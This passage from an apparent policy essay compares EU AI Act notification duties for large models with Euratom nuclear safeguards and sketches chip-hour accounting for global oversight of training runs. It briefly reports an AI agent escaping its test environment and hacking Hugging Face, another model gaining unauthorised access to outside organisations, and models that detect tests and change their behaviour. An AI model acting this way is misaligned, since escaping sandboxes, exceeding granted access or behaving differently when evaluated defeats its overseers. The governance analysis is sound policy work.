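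The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendments, a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI system need not answer, but any answer it gives must be accurate. The older article on models has no such category, so a provider that didn't answer a letter because of its title would have risked a Commission fine for not complying.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the system early. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information, which may have been part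 of the August round.

Accounts differ on how the Commission first heard about the OpenAI incident. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice arrived after the post.

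Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, partly because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet a provider has to notify the Commission of a large model while it is still in training, and the Code calls for safety work from then on. The Commission could therefore know about a model while the Act arguably does not regulate a dangerous test of it.

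On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In its reported statements from August to October, the Commission mentioned no refusal to answer, no completed model evaluation and no fine. So short a record is weak evidence about compliance. Euratom operators had been reporting for about thirty years before ANF Lingen received the first known sanction.

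Staffing may become a constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, while Euratom had 161 inspectors in 2014. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch, which makes the gap less serious. But AI developers release new models every few months, while a uranium plant runs in much the same way for decades. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but do not specify an amount.

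### How the duty compares with Euratom's

| | Euratom safeguards | AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Setting up a nuclear installation or holding nuclear material | Developing a model for the EU market that passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Timing of the first notice | At the design stage, with a full declaration at least 200 days before material arrives | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will pass it |
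| Frequency | Monthly reports and a yearly count | One notice per model, then safety reports and updates |
| Unit of account | Grams of nuclear material | FLOP used to train one model |
| On-site inspection | At all times, wherever the task requires | Technical access to the model, with no express right to enter premises |
| National authorities | Receive copies, comment on each plant's provisions and help inspectors get in | Almost no role for models; they supervise most other AI systems |
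| Sanctions | Warning, loss of benefits, administration, loss of material | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The largest difference is that Euratom keeps a running account of all the civil material in a plant, whether or not anyone plans to sell it. Under the AI Act, a company gives a single notice for each covered model it intends for the EU market. A developer that trains ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each uses nine times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in total, but does not have to give notice unless the Commission designates one of them. A company that trains a single larger model and never offers it or its output in Europe may not have to give notice either.

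The Commission cannot draw up a balance for AI as it does for uranium, because it does not know how many chips a developer has, how much computation they performed last month or how many copies of a finished model exist. It cannot calculate an equivalent of "material unaccounted for" because it has no record of opening stocks or deliveries. If a developer declared only half the computation used in a training run, no later report would contradict that figure. An evaluation might show that a model is more capable than its declared training would suggest, but that is weak evidence of underreporting, since the developer could have used a better training method.

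This is partly because the laws have different aims. The AI Act regulates products on a market, so its test is whether a model is safe enough to sell. Euratom inspectors check that nuclear material is used as declared, so uranium in storage is covered as much as uranium on sale. Under the Act, developers don't have to file a monthly return, and the Commission gets information that is closer to the actual risk. The Act works poorly when a company wants to keep a model to itself.

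The Commission's inspection powers are also uneven. The evaluation rules give it deep access to a model, but through technical means. The 2026 amendments allow on-site inspections for AI systems (the finished products) when the same company or group makes both the system and the underlying model. For example, if a chatbot runs on its maker's own model, AI Office staff can enter the company's premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. National police must help if the company resists. Where national law requires a court's permission, the court cannot question whether the inspection is necessary.

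AI Office staff who enter a developer's office to investigate a chatbot might well find records about the model behind it. The amendments let the AI Office use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, so it could perhaps also use those records in a case about the model. But the power to enter premises applies only in the EU, and a developer may train its models elsewhere. Euratom inspectors don't have this problem, because the uranium is in the plant they inspect.

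National governments have an even smaller role in reporting for AI models than for nuclear plants. The Commission has exclusive competence over the models, and providers have no general duty to copy their notices to a ministry. This has already avoided a delay. Member states had until August 2025 to name contact points for the parts of the Act they supervise, but only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to 高. If providers had been required to file through national authorities, many would have had nowhere to send a notice. The radiation protection rules of 1959 had similar problems while Euratom's plants were already reporting.

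The AI Act gives the Commission sanctions that it lacked at Lingen and Sellafield. The Commission can fine a developer in proportion to a careless mistake, without the government consent it needs to appoint administrators under Euratom, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the fine. But the AI Act's most severe sanctions are weaker than Euratom's. Under Euratom the Commission can take uranium away from a company, whereas a developer whose model is recalled from the EU market keeps the model and can go on using it in other countries.

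### Voluntary reports to the OECD

A few developers also report directly to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries that has no power over them. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments had agreed in 2023. Organisations fill in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several Japanese companies. The questionnaire covers how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, govern themselves, label AI-generated content and support safety research. The questions are about general practice, so a company can answer them all without declaring any training runs. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the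 answers or penalise omissions. Companies will evidently report to an international body even when no supranational law requires it, at least when they can choose what to disclose.

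## What a global reporting rule for AI training runs could take from Euratom

AI developers already notify the European Commission of their largest models, but no worldwide body receives declarations of training runs. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Few, if any, of the proposals draw on Euratom, although nuclear operators have filed accounts directly with its international inspectorate for more than sixty years.

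### Who would file under the main proposals

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the duty to report on states. Each government would report any training run above 10²² FLOP in its territory to a new technical body before the run starts. The report would include the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would also have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days after that.

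*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining national reporting with direct international monitoring. Companies would notify their own government before a large training run, and the largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors. An international agency would harmonise the national rules and monitor firms and chip clusters directly. Under a rival proposal, an International AI Organisation would mainly certify that each country regulates its companies properly. Belfield also wants a register of chip sales, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

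*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger role for firms that rent out computing power. These firms would have to check who their customers are, and a worldwide register would track the supply of chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on how owners use their chips, and four require an authority's approval before training. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, so it doesn't settle who should submit the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also leaves this open, since it uses "Prover" for whoever must demonstrate compliance, which could be a company or a state.

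Euratom also rarely appears in the wider literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Its listed search terms include the IAEA and CERN, the European physics laboratory, but not Euratom.

One likely reason is that many of these proposals aim to reassure the United States and China about each other. Inspectors would be checking a state's promise, so the state is the natural party to report. But the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons have made such a promise too, and their companies still file the accounts that the IAEA uses to check it.

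### From a fuel plant to a data centre

Most parts of the Euratom system have a plausible counterpart for AI. The natural unit of account is the chip-hour, or one AI chip available or in use for one hour.

| Euratom safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Who would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of an installation's basic technical characteristics | Description of a data centre's chips, connections and meters | Data-centre owner |
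| Advance notice of activities | Notice of a planned training run | Developer |
| Material balance area | The halls that hold the AI chips | Regional body, from the owner's description |
| Monthly inventory change report | Monthly account of chip-hours by use | Owner and developer, separately |
| Particular safeguard provisions | Rules fitted to one site | Regional body, after consulting the owner and its government |
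| The Community's reports to the IAEA | Checked accounts for a global agency | Regional body |

The main complication is that an AI training run often involves two companies, while a fuel plant has a single operator that holds the uranium and knows what it is for. An AI developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, which knows how many chip-hours it supplied but not necessarily what model they were used to train.

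This division could help expose false declarations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if developers declare their own chips and tasks, ordinary bookkeeping might not reveal deliberate misreporting. If the cloud company also files, the regional body can compare the two accounts, as the Commission compares a uranium shipment with its receipt. If the cloud company declares 30 million chip-hours supplied and the developer declares 20 million used, one of them has to explain the difference.

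The cloud company would need few new records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing and other commercial purposes. These records do not cover developers that own their data centres. For those developers, the regional body could still compare the reports that the seller and the buyer would each make of new chip deliveries.

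The first filing would describe the site. Euratom's 200-day notice for a new plant seems practical for a large data centre too, since building one takes longer than that. The second filing would announce a training run and could give the site, the number of chips, the start date, the expected computation and the model's general purpose.

Scher and colleagues ask for far more, including all the training code and data. Developers would resist sending these to a foreign office. A compromise could be to keep them at the developer's site, as Euratom does when it leaves sensitive drawings under seal at the plant. The draft treaty already partly does this by letting officials read the code and data at the site and barring inspectors from taking any storage devices away.

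The balance area should probably be smaller than the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that more than 80 percent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, and that some centres run classified government networks. A boundary around the AI chips would let inspectors count and meter them without entering the rest of the building. The 1973 agreement with the IAEA similarly allows a special balance area around a secret manufacturing step.

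Some rules would have to differ from site to site. These could include where the meters go, what speed to assume for each type of chip, and how to record work such as weather simulation that runs on AI chips but trains no model. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine the code for such work, or that the company could move the work to ordinary processors. A regional body could change one site's rules without reopening a treaty.

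Small holders of chips need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues propose a threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some university clusters. A national authority could file on behalf of laboratories with a few dozen chips, as it can for small holders of uranium under Euratom.

The regional body would check the monthly accounts, match them across borders and send the results to a global agency. That agency would still need to visit data centres and take its own measurements, or other governments would accuse the region of inspecting itself, a charge Euratom faced in 1958. States would declare what companies cannot, such as government-run clusters and exports of chip-making equipment.

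### One month of chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which an inspector measures how much computing a data centre did and checks whether the declared uses account for nearly all of it. The example below uses invented figures for one month at a data centre with 100,000 chips.

| Entry | Chip-hours (million) |
|---|---:|
| Available: 100,000 chips for 720 hours | 72 |
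| Declared training | − 55 |
| Serving users | − 12 |
| Idle | − 3 |
| Unexplained | 2 |

The unexplained 2 million chip-hours are 2.8 percent of the total, or as much as 2,800 chips running all month. To judge how much that matters, the inspector has to convert it into computation. Suppose each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed. The unexplained time could then have produced

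2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This gap is less than a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later. If the same gap appeared every month, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about halfway through the fourth month. The regional body would therefore have to add up the gaps over time, as an inspector would worry about a fuel plant that was 30 kg short every year.

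A lower threshold requires much more complete accounting. At the same rate, the unexplained chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in about ten days. To keep a month's unexplained computation below that limit, the operator would have to account for 99 percent of the data centre's chip-hours. For the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold, the figure would be 99.99 percent, which is hardly realistic.

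### How a declared run can hide another

How fast the chips compute is a larger uncertainty in this balance than the 2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues explain that nobody can read this speed directly, even with a power meter. Depending on the task and the engineering, a chip may run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum speed.

One of their methods starts from the declared computation, which inspectors verify separately, and works out how many chip-hours it should have taken:

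chip-hours explained = declared computation ÷ (maximum computation per chip-hour × share of the maximum achieved).

In the example, 55 million chip-hours at the assumed 40 percent of maximum speed correspond to a run of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sceptical inspector might think that good engineers could have reached 50 percent. The same run would then need only 44.5 million chip-hours, which leaves another 10.5 million unexplained.

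An honest developer with slightly slow software could not explain them, while a dishonest one that really reached 50 percent could have used them for a secret run of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one month. The uncertainty about the declared run is thus about five times as large as the gap in the balance. The fuel plant had a similar problem, since the measurement error on its receipts and shipments was much larger than the missing 30 kg.

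Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the range. Inspectors could compare the claimed speed with that of similar clusters, or check whether the power use over time fits the declared work. They could also repeat parts of the training on a secure cluster and check whether the results match. This is much like reweighing a few drums, although random behaviour in the hardware can make the results differ slightly even when the declaration is accurate.

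The balance would be most useful against crude understatement. If the developer declared only half of its training computation, 27.5 million of the 55 million chip-hours would have no declared use. The AI Act's single notice per model provides no such check.

It would be less useful against false labels, such as a developer recording secret training as idle time or as serving users. False idle time is easier to expose, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues think inspectors could roughly estimate a site's computation from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to notice large violations.

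Telling training from serving users is harder, particularly because some training methods have the model generate large amounts of text, much as it does when answering customers. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to fool it. A developer could also overstate the computation it declares by reporting the same job twice or submitting code that includes calculations it never ran.

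Chips that securely counted their own operations would solve part of this. Ansari reports an estimate that chip makers would need eighteen months to four years to develop them, and four more years to get enough of them into use. Until then, a reporting system would have to rely on filed accounts, outside meters and inspectors.

Baker and colleagues recommend responding to any remaining gap by first asking for clarification, then investigating the site or activity involved more closely if the answer is unsatisfactory. The Commission handles discrepancies at a fuel plant in much the same way.

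### Data centres that nobody declares

All of this concerns declared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes the "correctness" of declarations from their "completeness", which requires them to cover every chip that could train a model. Inspectors could find that the accounts at one data centre balance perfectly and still not know about another that was never reported. The paper proposes detecting hidden computing by accounting for electricity across the national grid, but it does not cover sites that generate their own power.

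Koopmanschap and Barten give some idea of how much could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining chips, about 3.4 million, belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch also located large data centres that hold 15 percent of the total. That search covered only the most visible sites, so governments could presumably find many more.

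Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a 10-megawatt site could train a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models come to need less computation, finding hidden sites will be the first part of an AI agreement to fail.

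Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a few companies can make them. If every new chip is entered in the accounts at the factory, hidden data centres have to rely on older ones. But the tracking would have to withstand smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

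Direct reporting contributes little to finding hidden data centres, just as it would have done little to reveal Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. A company won't declare a data centre it is hiding to anyone, and a government won't make a company declare one that the government itself wants hidden.

### Why chips suit this kind of accounting

At declared sites, chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium. They can be counted individually, carry serial numbers and, unlike uranium, leave no residue in pipes. An inventory of 100,000 chips should match the records exactly, whereas a fuel plant always has some material unaccounted for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also closes a loophole by treating broken chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction.

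The industry is also concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects international rules to concern five to ten of the biggest developers. These companies already measure chip-hours because they pay for them, and they employ people who understand the figures. They would also prefer a single reporting form to a dozen slightly different ones.

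Baker and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. Training data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so a company can hide or move them easily. Large clusters of AI chips are bulky and have few other uses, so inspectors can watch them without intruding on much unrelated activity.

### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Hatz summarises the arguments against nuclear comparisons. Critics say that AI is a general technology rather than a single kind of weapon, and that it is digital and hard to detect. They also say that private actors do much of the research, that experts disagree about the danger, and that the field changes quickly and unpredictably.

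Some of these objections are weaker against Euratom than against the IAEA. Private companies are a problem for a system built around states, but Euratom was designed to deal with companies. Euratom also did not depend on agreement about the danger, since its members included a country that was building a bomb. Members had to agree only that users should declare how they would use civil material and then use it that way. Governments that disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe might still agree that developers should declare large runs truthfully.

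Belfield answers the objection that AI is only software by pointing out that training requires enormous physical equipment. The objection still holds once training ends, because a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Euratom can follow uranium from the fuel plant to the reactor and into storage, but stocktaking would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy of a model, because the original would still be there.

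Gomes shows how quickly this kind of accounting stops covering models once they are published. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. In one experiment, researchers spent less than $0.20 to weaken a model's safety training with ten examples, a change too small to show up in any chip-hour report.

A training account also measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects to the IAEA comparison because inspectors can physically verify nuclear material but have no equivalent way to verify an AI system's capabilities. Recent models can even detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Developers would therefore have to report safety evaluations as well as chip-hours, and those evaluations would be harder to check.

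Nuclear inspectors can often reweigh uranium a month later, and they can rely on yearly stocktakings for much of their evidence. A training run can't be measured again once it is over, because it leaves only meter readings and logs. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to secure its evidence while the chips were running, and its main evidence would come from seals and cameras, which Euratom uses to supplement its accounts.

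The accounts would also age quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to make any fixed FLOP threshold out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After two years, one month's gap of 2 million chip-hours would be enough to train a model that would take four months of such gaps today. Faster chips would add to the problem by doing more computation in each chip-hour.

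Euratom's general regulation is a poor model for updating rules, since the 2005 version lasted twenty years. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. That is a better fit for AI, although companies would find it hard to plan a training run under a threshold that could change suddenly.

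Hatz accepts many of the differences but argues that comparisons remain useful. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about what will not work, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. The chip-hour balance is not a true material balance, but it is similarly useful because a regulator who tries to construct it learns that verifying the efficiency of declared runs matters more than closing a 2.8 percent gap.

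### Without a common court

Euratom's reporting rules work because its members share a court and directly binding law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that the AI Act rests on the same kind of law. The United States, China and Japan share no such law, so a global agency could not compel an American developer to file a report.

A global rule could begin with a smaller group of countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that all the strongest verification systems in the nuclear field grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered little more than research reactors. A regional group could develop the forms and meters, and show other governments what the accounts reveal and how much they cost.

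Which countries join matters more for AI than it did for Euratom. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. A European group would therefore receive reports on only a small part of the world's AI training, unless it also required foreign developers to report as a condition of selling in Europe.

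Belfield considers a group of American allies more likely than one that includes China. Such a group would cover most of the chips and could offer access to them as an incentive. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export advanced chips only to countries that met the international standards. In the 1950s, Euratom's founders likewise accepted controls partly to obtain American fuel.

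Taiwan would be important because it makes most of the chips. Its diplomatic status need not exclude it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

A group of allies would not reassure China, just as Euratom did not reassure the Soviet Union. Hatz reports a related warning from studies of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals may view an AI agreement the same way if it protects one country's lead. The group would have to let outsiders check its records, as Euratom did under the 1973 agreement.

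Each country could instead pass its own law with the same filing duty. The law would name the international office as the recipient, so a developer in California and one in Tokyo would send it the same form by the same deadline. National laws can copy such duties closely, as Britain's did when it left Euratom. They can also turn treaty duties into duties for companies, as a 1998 US law did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

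This approach is weak because every legislature has to act and then keep its law in line with the others. Waiting for national legislation delayed Euratom's 1959 radiation protection standards. British reporting rules have also diverged enough from the IAEA's format to cause mismatches in the accounts. Governments could reduce this risk by leaving the reporting form out of their laws and letting the international office update it.

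Each government would still decide whether to punish its own companies. If an American developer filed a false report, the office could ask questions and inform the other members, but only the United States could prosecute. But a government would have less control over the information than if it filed the reports itself. To keep a company's report from the office, it would have to change the law or tell the company to break it, and the office would notice the missing report within weeks.
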